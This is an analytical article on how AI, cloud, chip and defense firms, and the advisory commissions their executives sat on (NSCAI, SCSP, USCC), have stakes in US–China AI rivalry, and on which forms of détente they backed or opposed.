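# Commercial and advisory stakes of AI firms in US–China AI rivalry

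## AI détente and what a commercial stake in rivalry means

The United States and China compete to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to control the chips that run them and to put them to military use. Some American companies earn money from that competition. Defense-technology firms sell drones and targeting software to the Pentagon, which plans for a war with China, and developers of large AI models have begun selling to the Pentagon too. Chip makers, by contrast, lose Chinese customers because of US export rules. Executives from several AI and defense companies have also sat on the commissions that advise Congress about the rivalry. Critics suspect that these executives would resist any easing of it, but their response would depend a good deal on the kind of easing proposed.

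### Six forms of détente

Historians use the word détente for the relaxation of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. AI détente, by analogy, is any agreed easing of US–China rivalry over AI. It can take six forms:

- Incident channels: the two governments keep a line open, so that one can tell the other that a rogue AI agent now attacking its hospitals escaped from a test and is not an act of war. Washington and Beijing took up this idea in their talks of 2026.
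- Human control of military AI: both presidents pledge that a person, never a program, will decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.
- Shared testing practice: American and Chinese laboratories settle on one test for whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and swap methods without swapping models.
- Freer trade in chips and models: Washington drops the license that a US company needs before it can sell a certain AI chip in China.
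- Slower frontier development, or pacing: developers in both countries wait an agreed number of months before they train a more capable model, so that safety work can keep up.
- Verified limits: both states cap the computing power that may go into any one model, and inspectors count the chips in each other's data centers.

A company can welcome one of these measures and oppose another. A weapons maker would lose no orders because of a hotline, or a pledge on human control that covered only nuclear launches, but a pledge covering all lethal weapons would affect products now on sale. Admiral John Aquilino, as head of US forces in the Pacific, wanted drone swarms that could ideally hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, a 2024 brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint. That is one target every 86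 seconds, and it is hard to see how a person could weigh each strike at that rate. Pacing AI development would affect the frontier labs, which train the most capable general models and depend on releasing new ones.

The AI industry is divided over trade with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, observed in 2025 that tight limits on chip exports were closing off a huge market and had left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. Chip sellers stand to gain from a détente that loosens those limits.

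Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose verified limits on security grounds in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from the power that AI could add to a state, which they also say is why both countries invest so heavily. Someone could accept their whole case against arms control and still want a hotline. Hochberg has founded and sold semiconductor companies, but their argument should be judged on its premises, as should the arguments of executives with much larger holdings.

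### How a stake turns into opposition

The usual account begins with arithmetic, and the economist Mancur Olson made it famous in the 1960s. When a policy brings large gains to a few firms and spreads its cost thinly over everybody else, the firms have reason to organize and the public barely notices. Hartung and Semler (2025), in *Profits of War*, a joint report of the Quincy Institute and Brown University's Costs of War project, count $771 billion in Pentagon contracts to just five arms makers between 2020 and 2024. Spread over some 340 million US residents, that is about $450 a person a year. Lockheed Martin, which received $313 billion of it, will send people to Washington over a five percent change in the total. A taxpayer with $23 at issue will not. (The sum is no measure of waste, since the government got aircraft and missiles for it, and much of it has little to do with China.)

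Rivalry also raises the chance of war and of accidents in rushed military AI programs. These risks are unpriced and fall on everyone, including people abroad who have no vote in the matter.

Firms then need a way to reach officials. Hartung and Semler count 950 arms-industry lobbyists in 2024, 220 more than in 2020, and find that the industry aims its campaign money at the committees that write the Pentagon's budget. People also move between government posts and the companies they oversaw or bought from, a practice known as the revolving door. Recently, officials have also been leaving for investment firms. Hartung and Semler cite an investigation by Eric Lipton of the *New York Times*, which found at least 50 former Pentagon officials who went to venture capital or private equity firms with military investments between 2019 and 2023. The Quincy Institute adds that the law does not treat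 former officers in such jobs as lobbyists, so the limits on lobbying their old offices do not apply to them.

Advisory commissions offer a less visible route to influence. Hartung and Semler give two examples in which, they write, most members had ties to the arms industry. One is the Strategic Posture Commission, whose October 2023 report laid out scenarios for a large nuclear buildup. The source they cite for its members' ties dates from April 2019, more than four years before the report, so it cannot establish who sat on the commission. Their other example has better support. A commission that Congress set up to review defense strategy proposed raising the Pentagon budget by three to five percent a year above inflation, and later budgets tracked the proposal. However, a Congress already inclined to spend more might have done the same without the commission.

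AI firms also have the advantage of knowing things the government does not. Most AI breakthroughs come from industry, unlike those in nuclear weapons, as Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* notes. An official who wants to know how far China lags, or whether inspectors could verify a cap on training, has to ask people whose employers have a stake in the answer. This matters even if no one lies. When Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks toured technology companies in December 2023 to discuss the challenge from China, executives chose what she saw, which included autonomous vehicles and AI-equipped satellites.

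All of this puts pressure on policy but does not control it. The United States signed arms-limitation treaties with the Soviet Union in 1972 and 1987 despite having a very large arms industry, and it left Afghanistan in 2021. According to Hartung and Semler, contractors' revenues stayed high after the withdrawal largely because the Pentagon had turned to China as its main concern. An industry may have little reason to oppose a particular peace if another threat keeps the budget up.

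### Eisenhower's warning and its heirs

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave the classic statement of the worry on January 17, 1961, three days before he left office. He told Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", by which he meant the new combination of a huge standing military and a permanent arms industry (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*). He also said the country needed that industry, though people who quote the warning often leave this out. "Unsought" means that influence can build up without a plot, simply because so many jobs, careers and towns come to depend on the same spending.

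Two other passages in Eisenhower's farewell address bear more directly on AI. In one, he feared that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite", and also warned of the opposite danger, that federal money could dominate scholars. In the other, he called disarmament a continuing imperative and admitted he was disappointed by how little of it he had achieved.

For much of the period since, Silicon Valley played a marginal role. According to a Quincy Institute brief, it supplied parts for Cold War missiles, drifted away in the 1990s when the internet offered faster money, and kept its distance from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Competition with China suited it better, because officials framed it as a race for technological superiority. Investors followed, though nobody knows exactly how much they have invested. The brief cites three newspaper estimates of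 about $6 billion a year, $33 billion in 2022 alone, and $125 billion over four years. González (2024), in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, describes the result as an expansion of Eisenhower's military-industrial complex from the Washington area to California. Bego (2026) of Chatham House, in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, lists "patriotic tech", which blurs the line between civil and military work, among current trends.

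The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of an arms race with China brings AI companies government patronage, protection from regulation, and such strategic importance that the state could not let them fail. It lists three legislative proposals that met the China argument in Congress: a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022, and a broad AI accountability bill. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the institute says it believes an unsubstantiated story about a race is also speeding untested systems into military use. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, makes much the same point in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War*.

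These groups are advocates, and their best numbers describe the old arms industry. Hartung and Semler acknowledge that SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril were not yet among the top Pentagon contractors in 2024. It is reasonable to guess, but not yet shown, that AI companies will behave as Lockheed has. The newer companies and the big contractors also don't form one bloc. Anduril has published an essay dismissing the big contractors as unable to build future weapons, and the two groups may end up competing for the same budget.

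### Other reasons to sound like a hawk

When an executive with defense contracts says that America must beat China to advanced AI, profit is one of at least four possible explanations.

The executive may simply believe it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that concern in Washington grew partly from a conviction that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a dominance that no rival could undo. Anyone who believes this should want to race whether or not it is profitable. The threat also appears real. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which they release as open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

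The belief may instead have come before the job, since defense companies attract people who already think the country is in danger and repel people who do not. This sorting was partly visible at Google in 2018, when some 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to improve drone targeting, and dozens resigned. Google let the contract lapse, and Anduril, whose founders had set out to build weapons, took a leading role. Such selection doesn't make anyone insincere, but it still shapes the debate, because contracts and venture capital give the people drawn to defense work a much louder voice than the rest.

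The last possibility is that companies say what their customer, the government, wants to hear. When Hicks announced Replicator, a program for cheap drones in large numbers, in August 2023, she told an audience of contractors that its target was the Chinese military. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy based on the premise that moving too slowly is now the greater risk. However, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that funding did not follow Hegseth's strategy. That makes for a useful test, because firms that merely echo demand should lose interest when the orders fail to arrive.

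The explanations matter because they imply different behavior if détente comes. A company that sincerely believes in the rivalry would oppose verified limits even if it had plenty of orders from other customers. A company motivated by money might accept other contracts instead, and one that follows the government's lead would presumably support negotiations if the government entered them.

Speech alone is not enough to tell the four apart, because all four usually predict the same speech. Timing helps somewhat. If someone held a view for years before owning the shares, profit did not create the view, though it may have kept the view from changing. Mike Gallagher argued for a new cold war with China and joined Palantir after leaving Congress. The Quincy Institute presents him as a case where economic and ideological incentives coincide, and because they coincide, his case doesn't show which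 of the two was at work. Comparison with people who have no stake also helps, but such people are hard to find. Hartung and Semler cite figures showing that the Center for a New American Security received $6.6 million from military contractors between 2019 and 2023. They concede that it is often unclear whether such money changes a think tank's views or goes to think tanks that already agree with the funders.

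The best evidence of sincerity comes from cases where a company's stated beliefs conflict with its profits. A chip executive who calls China a danger and supports export controls that shrink the company's own sales is probably sincere. One who calls China a danger in every speech except those about chip sales probably doesn't believe it strongly, if at all. But a position that costs a company money may still benefit it overall, so judging sincerity requires weighing how much the company gives up against what it might gain. A company might give up small sales in China to win favor with the Pentagon, a much larger customer, and a lab that is ahead might like a slowdown that preserves its lead.

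### The exposure share

A rough measure of the stake is the exposure share, the part of a company's revenue that comes from buyers whose purchases rest on rivalry with China:

exposure share = rivalry-dependent revenue ÷ total revenue

A hypothetical drone maker has revenue of $2 billion. It earns $600 million from drones that the Navy buys for a possible war in the Pacific. Another $300 million comes from logistics software that the Army would want anyway but defends before Congress partly by pointing to China. The remaining $1.1 billion comes from farms, ports and European governments. A strict count of the company's stake in US–China rivalry includes only the Navy drones, which make up 30 percent of revenue. Including the software raises the share to 45 percent, so it is more honest to report the range.

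The company would lose less than even the lower figure. A hotline would not change the Navy's order. If an agreement led the Navy to buy a quarter fewer drones, the company would lose $150 million, or 7.5 percent of its revenue. It would lose less if the Navy found another reason to buy them, as the Pentagon did after Afghanistan.

In other respects, the exposure share understates a company's stake, because it counts only current revenue, while investors also pay for expected growth. Suppose they value the drone maker at $40 billion, $10 billion for its existing business and $30 billion for the growth they expect in Pacific drones. If the same agreement halves that expected growth, the company loses $15 billion, or 37.5 percent of its value, compared with 7.5 percent of its revenue. Founders and employees who hold shares will bear the larger loss.

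An exposure share leaves out contracts that a company only hopes to win. Rebellion Defense, a start-up backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reached a valuation of $1 billion within two years of its founding. According to the Quincy Institute, it raised venture capital before it had won any contracts and staked its future on selling the Pentagon one AI tool for battlefield operations. It never made the sale, and its chief executive resigned in 2023. At its peak valuation, the company depended heavily on military demand but had almost no revenue, so an exposure share would not have shown that dependence.

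Revenue figures also leave out the benefit of avoiding regulation. The AI Now Institute cites OpenAI's argument to the government that a broader right to train on copyrighted material is a matter of national security. That argument has nothing to do with military sales. A company with no military customers and an exposure share of zero could still lose its best argument against a costly law if the rivalry eased.

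## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to review advances in AI and recommend what the government should do about them. Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman from New York, introduced the founding bill that March, and it passed as part of the annual defense authorization act. The act's section on the commission, U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, provided for 15 members and placed the commission in the executive branch. Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, objected that members of Congress would appoint 12 of the 15. He argued that the separation of powers barred such a body from belonging to the executive branch, so his administration would treat it as independent.

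### Who sat on it

The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees appointed one commissioner each, for a total of 12, split evenly between Republican and Democratic choices. The Defense Department appointed two more and the Commerce Department one. Inside Defense compiled the list from congressional records.

| Member | Position around the time of appointment | Appointed by |
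|---|---|---|
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes (R) |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R) |
| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Adam Smith (D) |
| Andrew Moore | Head of AI, Google Cloud | Defense Department |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | Mac Thornberry (R) |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, venture firm Alsop Louie | Commerce Department |
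| Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund | Mark Warner (D) |
| William Mark | Head of computing research, SRI International | Defense Department |
| Robert Work | Former deputy defense secretary | Jack Reed (D) |
| Katharina McFarland | Former Pentagon acquisition chief | Jim Inhofe (R) |
| Jason Matheny | Former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Richard Burr (R) |
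| Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications commissioner | Frank Pallone (D) |
| Steve Chien | AI group supervisor, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D) |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune (R) |
| Ken Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Bill Nelson (D) |

Schmidt became chair and Work vice chair. Warner had first picked a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. No similar restriction kept the heads of companies that sold to the Pentagon from serving.

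The four sitting executives at the top of the table all worked for companies with large cloud-computing businesses. The Pentagon was then choosing a supplier for its biggest cloud contract, JEDI, which had a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. Oracle and Amazon were fighting over it in court when Catz and Jassy joined the commission. Microsoft won it in October 2019, and the Pentagon canceled it in July 2021. Google had dropped out of the bidding before the commission first met. Even at its ceiling, JEDI would have averaged only $1 billion a year, a modest sum for companies of this size, so their exposure shares were probably low. Among the other commissioners, Louie sat on technical advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin, and Schmidt still advised Alphabet, Google's parent company.

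### The final report and the money

The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Its central claim concerned China. Later that month, Schmidt, Work and colleagues told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* (2021) that America's technological lead was under threat for the first time since World War II. They wrote that China had the means and the ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends held.

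NSCAI's chapter on China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, is more measured. It acknowledges that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, and gives China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it. Schmidt had been blunter at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in September 2020, whose transcript was published as *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). He called China a peer and no longer a near peer, though he added that in most cases it did not lead. He put the gap at a year or two and summed up his approach as "We want America to win."

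The commissioners asked for $40 billion to expand AI research and widen access to it. They called this a "modest down payment", VentureBeat reported, and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions eventually. They also wanted Congress to double non-defense AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022. The Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research that year, according to Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group.

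Much of this money would have gone to universities and government laboratories, but some would have reached the commissioners' employers, because the plan included a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing. It also called for a common digital infrastructure at the Pentagon, faster procurement, and government help in "creating markets for AI". Only a few American companies could supply cloud services on that scale, and four of them had an executive on the commission. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) concludes that companies such as Google, Oracle and Amazon stood to profit from the recommendations. It also criticizes the commissioners for praising privacy and accountability without proposing specific protections for individuals.

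### What became law

The commission sent Congress recommendations every quarter before it published its final report. The House version of the defense bill for fiscal 2021 included 11 provisions derived from the first batch, most of them about recruiting and training AI specialists. Those provisions might not have survived into the final act, but in their March 2021 testimony Schmidt and colleagues thanked Congress for adopting "a number of" their recommendations in the previous year's defense act. The commission claimed in September 2021 that its work had inspired hundreds of bills, some of them already law.

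That last figure is the commission's own and deserves some caution, since a bill can resemble a recommendation without being based on it. Stefanik, who wrote the founding bill, also sponsored the 11 provisions with James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee. Congress had asked for advice from people it chose, on a subject where its leaders already wanted action. The commission's drafting probably mattered more than its persuasion, because it gave busy legislators finished statutory text.

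Semiconductor policy is the biggest example of possible influence. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to subsidize factories at home. In 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which included large subsidies for domestic chipmaking. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues in *Working the Refs* that Schmidt and people acting for him played a major role in shaping the law, and that his investments could benefit from it. Chip shortages and fear of depending on Taiwan were also pushing Congress toward subsidizing chipmaking.

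### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt's finances have drawn the most criticism, because he led the commission while investing in the industry it advised on. When he joined, he filed a 38-page disclosure of his financial interests, far longer than his colleagues' filings. EPIC requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government withheld every page, so the public could not compare the chair's advice with his holdings. The refusal does not imply that he had something to hide, because part-time federal advisers usually file such forms confidentially and ethics officials can read them. The commission also resisted opening its meetings and records, and EPIC had to sue to get a court order requiring it to do so.

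PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* relays a count of at least 57 AI start-ups that had money from Schmidt's venture funds or from funds in which he held a stake. Seven of the start-ups won government contracts or support. The total includes investments by funds that other people may have run, so it may overstate how many he picked himself. Winters names specific holdings, including the data company Abacus.AI, a 20 percent stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, and the military software start-up Rebellion Defense. His list dates from April 2022, six months after the commission closed, and does not show what Schmidt owned at each point during its work. The Revolving Door Project, another advocacy group, reports that Innovation Endeavors, a venture firm that Schmidt co-founded, invested in companies that won multimillion-dollar federal contracts while he chaired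 the commission and the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel.

None of these critics traces a particular recommendation to a particular holding. The commissioners asked for more spending on AI generally, and anyone with a broad AI portfolio would gain something from that. In one way this makes the conflict harder to manage, because a chair who owned a single drone company could sit out discussions of drones, but a chair with stakes in dozens of AI companies cannot sit out every discussion on a commission about AI.

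### The Chinese connections

Schmidt also had money in China. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, his family's private foundation put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group. Hillhouse had launched a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and had led a funding round in Yitu, whose facial recognition Chinese police use. The commission's final report later cited Hillhouse, a "$60 billion behemoth", as an example of what the West had to compete with. When the Tech Transparency Project published its findings in April 2024, the foundation's latest tax filing showed that it still held more than $16 million in the feeder fund.

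The group also obtained emails about Schmidt's trip to Beijing in November 2019. That September, an employee of his private venture, Schmidt Futures, had asked the commission's staff to suggest people for him to meet "in a personal capacity", and a research director agreed to help. In Beijing, Schmidt dined with Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, and appeared with Neil Shen, who ran Sequoia Capital's Chinese business. He also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a Tsinghua University summary of that meeting, he told her that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI. Two weeks earlier, he and Work had written to Congress that rivals would use AI to threaten Americans.

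The Tech Transparency Project treats all this as hypocrisy. Its strongest point is the request for staff help, because Schmidt was a special government employee, and such employees may not use subordinates' official time for personal business. But the investment is hard to reconcile with the theory that Schmidt had a financial reason to stoke rivalry, because a holder of Chinese AI shares loses when tension rises and gains when trade reopens. The investment was also a very small part of his wealth. Forbes put his fortune at $39.2 billion in July 2026, and even if he had only a third of that in 2019, $17 million would have been little more than a thousandth of it. What he told Fu could equally have been a guest's politeness or his real opinion, since someone can want to outcompete a country without wanting to make an enemy of it.

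None of these groups reports a finding that Schmidt broke an ethics rule, and the Tech Transparency Project suggests only that the staff request could have violated one. Congress also wanted industry on the commission. Schmidt and colleagues openly described the members as a mix of technologists, business executives, academics and security officials, and it would be hard to study AI without the companies that build it. Eleven of the 15 members were not sitting executives at the four cloud companies, and all 11 voted for the final report. Their votes make it unlikely that the companies imposed conclusions on an unwilling group, although appointing committees can also choose members who already agree.

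### Which forms of détente the commissioners backed

If the commission had simply served companies that profit from rivalry, its report should be hostile to every kind of easing. It is not.

The commissioners proposed two standing dialogues with Beijing. The first was a strategic security dialogue, modeled on an existing one with Russia, in which military officers and diplomats would discuss how AI might turn a crisis into a war. China had resisted such talks for nearly a decade, but the commissioners saw signs of new interest and wanted to encourage it. The second would cover science and technology, including joint work on climate and health as well as disputes over data and intellectual property. The commissioners insisted on keeping the two separate so that wider US–China politics would not disrupt talks about escalation. Neither dialogue is a hotline for incidents, though the security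 dialogue would be an obvious place to set one up.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* urges the United States to declare that only humans may authorize a nuclear launch, and to press Russia and China for the same commitment. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but thought they could still help, because a government that trusts its rivals not to automate their launch systems has less reason to automate its own. The Pentagon included a commitment to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024.

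The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. States had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Checking compliance would require inspectors to read the code inside other countries' weapons, which no military would allow. They thought Russia and China would probably sign and then cheat, so a treaty would mainly constrain the United States and its allies.

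These positions are in some tension, because the commissioners accepted an unverifiable promise about nuclear launch but treated the lack of verification as an almost decisive objection to a weapons ban. The best defense is that a state gains little by secretly letting a computer start a nuclear war but could gain a good deal by secretly fielding faster drones. The commissioners also left room to regulate particular types of weapon once inspectors could check compliance. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* highlights both the rejection of a treaty and the worry that unchecked use of these weapons could cause unintended escalation.

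Profit doesn't explain the commission's stance on weapons especially well. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google mostly sold the government computing and software, so a ban on autonomous weapons would have cost them much less than a drone maker. The commissioners were also endorsing existing US policy, as they noted. A panel with the same former Pentagon officials but no corporate members might well have reached the same view.

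The commission gave the other forms of détente mixed treatment. It wanted to develop standards for building and testing autonomous weapons, working with allies first. It even raised the possibility of giving Russia and China design features that prevent unauthorized use of such weapons. To prepare for verified limits, it asked the Defense and Energy Departments to develop ways to show other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets.

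The commission wanted allies to join in export controls on chipmaking equipment, but it called for "targeted disentanglement" from China and warned against cutting all research and commercial ties. Its plan called throughout for more speed and did not propose slowing frontier development. Schmidt has kept to that position since. He opposed the six-month pause on new models that some researchers and executives proposed in 2023, saying it would "simply benefit China".

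The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* shows how critics read the recommendations as a whole. The criticism is fair about proportion, since the proposals for talks are a small part of a plan to outspend and outbuild China. The dialogues and the nuclear pledge cost the companies nothing. Pacing would have been expensive for Google and Microsoft, but hardly anyone in Washington was proposing it in 2021, so the commissioners' silence is little evidence of whether they would have supported it. Commercial interest is easier to see in the spending requests, which the commissioners justified by pointing to China.

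### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt soon founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Fortune (2025) reported that he chairs it and remains its main funder. SCSP operates as a subsidiary of his family's foundation, which also invested in the Hillhouse feeder fund. The Tech Transparency Project infers from this that Chinese AI companies may be funding SCSP indirectly. The inference is weak because any returns on one $17 million holding would be a small part of what the Schmidts can give.

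SCSP hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, who became SCSP's president, and Work helped to set it up. Schmidt and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, modeled it on a Rockefeller project of the 1950s, and Bajraktari has said that they liked that project's "focus on a competitor". SCSP says it builds on the commission's work and widens its scope beyond AI. Because it is privately funded, SCSP can continue for as long as its donor likes, whereas the commission had to close on schedule. It is also not subject to the open-records law, which EPIC's lawsuit established applied to the commission.

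SCSP's origins and leadership give mixed evidence about whether it would support talks with China. The commission had asked for a security dialogue with Beijing years before the two governments agreed in September 2026 to open AI talks, so SCSP, which claims the commission's legacy, could support them without changing position. Its chair has consistently argued against slowing AI development, although in 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed a crash government program to reach superintelligence first. The other SCSP programs listed in *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, a paper on the future of work, cover robotics, quantum computing and fusion energy. These are areas of competition with China and give little indication of what SCSP would want from a negotiation.

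The program on work is a partnership with the chip designer Nvidia. SCSP (2026) announced the members of a joint task force in March. Bajraktari and Nvidia's co-founder Chris Malachowsky were co-chairs alongside Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner. Warner had appointed Darby to the original commission. The members included Griffiths, a former commissioner; Chan Park, OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy; and Gina Raimondo, who as commerce secretary had restricted the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China.

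The task force released its final report on December 2, 2026, two months later than first planned. SCSP's *Bipartisan Task Force Releases Final Report on AI* (2026) urges action within 24 months. The 19 recommendations cover labor data, access to AI, education, support for workers and the distribution of economic gains, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). Those subjects do not include chip exports, so Nvidia, which wants to sell more in China, got no direct help with that. It did get to work with two senators for most of a year, under the name of a group whose predecessor had called for tighter controls on chip technology.

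## The 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won his second term, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a race to AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. Schmidt's commission had paired its requests for money with proposals for two dialogues with Beijing, but the USCC's recommendation included neither a dollar figure nor any diplomacy. No USCC member ran an AI, chip or cloud company, so the recommendation is a good case for examining how much a call to race depends on the involvement of industry executives.

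### A commission that watches China

Congress created the USCC in October 2000, around the time it approved permanent normal trade relations with China. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress accepted closer trade but wanted a body to monitor both China and the executive branch. The commission's formal mandate, according to USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), is to report on "the national security implications of the bilateral trade and economic relationship". It cannot make policy. It holds about six hearings a year, receives classified briefings, and sends Congress an annual report of about 800 pages.

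Unlike Schmidt's commission, it has no closing date. The party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of its 12 members, who serve two-year terms. Many are former officials, congressional aides and scholars. Kuiken spent two decades on Capitol Hill, partly as national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader who appointed him. Leland Miller, whom Speaker Mike Johnson appointed, runs China Beige Book, a firm that sells data on the Chinese economy.

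The commission can be hawkish without corporate members. Party leaders can pick like-minded members, and a body whose job is to find dangers in trade with China gets most of its attention when it finds some. If US–China tensions eased, the commission would lose some relevance but no revenue. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a trade law firm's summary, describes the commission's stance as generally hardline.

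Kuiken says people in Congress spend their days on "the alligators closest to the boat" while the commission looks further ahead. This may help explain why the commission took up AGI when few members of Congress had.

### What the recommendation offered suppliers

Cate Burgan of the trade publication MeriTalk counted 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), six of them about competition in emerging technology. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp" (evidently meaning "surpass") "the sharpest human minds at every task". The two parts of this definition set different goals, because a system could match an ordinary person at everything and still be worse at mathematics than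 the best mathematicians. A contractor could therefore claim success on reaching the lower goal or keep drawing funds until it reached the higher one.

The commissioners proposed two actions, one of which was to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others".

Congress usually provides money a year at a time, so a company that builds something expensive for the government may lose its customer before it recovers the cost. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases, and usually to pay compensation if it cancels. Suppose a company needs $6 billion to build a data center. With a one-year contract worth $2 billion, it has to bet that Congress will renew the money at least twice. It could use a five-year contract worth $10 billion to get a bank loan for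 the construction.

Such a contract would also make a company more dependent on rivalry. Because the program's stated purpose was a race, all of the money would count toward the exposure share. A contract worth $2 billion a year would provide 4 percent of total revenue at a hypothetical cloud company with $48 billion in other revenue, and a third at a younger AI lab with $4 billion in other revenue.

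The other action was a "DX" rating for the AI supply chain. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on a Korean War statute, federal agencies can put their orders ahead of commercial ones. These priority orders carry either a DO rating or the higher DX rating, and suppliers generally have to fill DX orders first. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of programs, such as submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

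Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who joined the White House science office the following year, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the rating would give the government first claim on every AI chip Nvidia sold, the chips already running in American data centers, the labs' models, the data services of companies such as Scale AI, and industrial transformers. The rating would not allow officials to seize private property, but Ball thought it came close to command-and-control power over anything the project needed. He wrote that the project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years.

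The rating's value would depend on a company's place in the supply chain. A contractor building the government's data center could pass the rating down to its vendors and get electrical transformers ahead of commercial rivals. A chip maker that already sells everything it can produce would gain much less, because federal rules generally forbid charging more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, and it would have to make its best customers wait. An AI lab left out of the program would be worst off, since it would have to compete for the remaining chips.

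Under the program, the government would have paid contractors for speed, so even those with no previous reason to oppose pacing and verified limits would have had one.

### The evidence for a Chinese race

Ball suspected that someone had inserted the recommendation late. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report, and the phrasing did not match the surrounding prose. The report's chapter on technology competition, which covered AI, made no case for the project. He tentatively concluded that some or all of the report's authors had included the recommendation to test public reaction.

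He also noted that the commissioners had not said whether the government would merge the leading labs, who would then choose between their technical approaches, or whether the labs' many foreign employees could work on the project. He doubted the Manhattan Project analogy because AGI might turn out to be more like electricity, which makes weapons possible but is not itself a weapon. He also did not think an American victory was certain, because China can build power plants and substations quickly and could choose to gather its chips in one place.

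The report has a larger gap in its evidence about China's intentions. Jacob Helberg, then a commissioner, told Reuters on the day of publication that "China is racing towards AGI", but nothing in the report's 793 pages and 344 endnotes supports that claim. China's leaders have long said that they want to lead the world in AI, and a 2017 government plan set 2030 as the date. But that plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which is an ordinary industrial target and far from a goal of building AGI. The report also contains basic mistakes. It refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a closed model when OpenAI is a company. These mistakes don't refute the recommendation, but they suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft closely.

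Kuiken and Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, defended the proposal in an interview with Axios in February 2025. Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He said the government would have to contract with AI companies for the work, as it had used contractors for the Apollo program and the original Manhattan Project. Asked whether people might lose control of such a system, he replied that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. He did not say whether any owner of AGI could control it.

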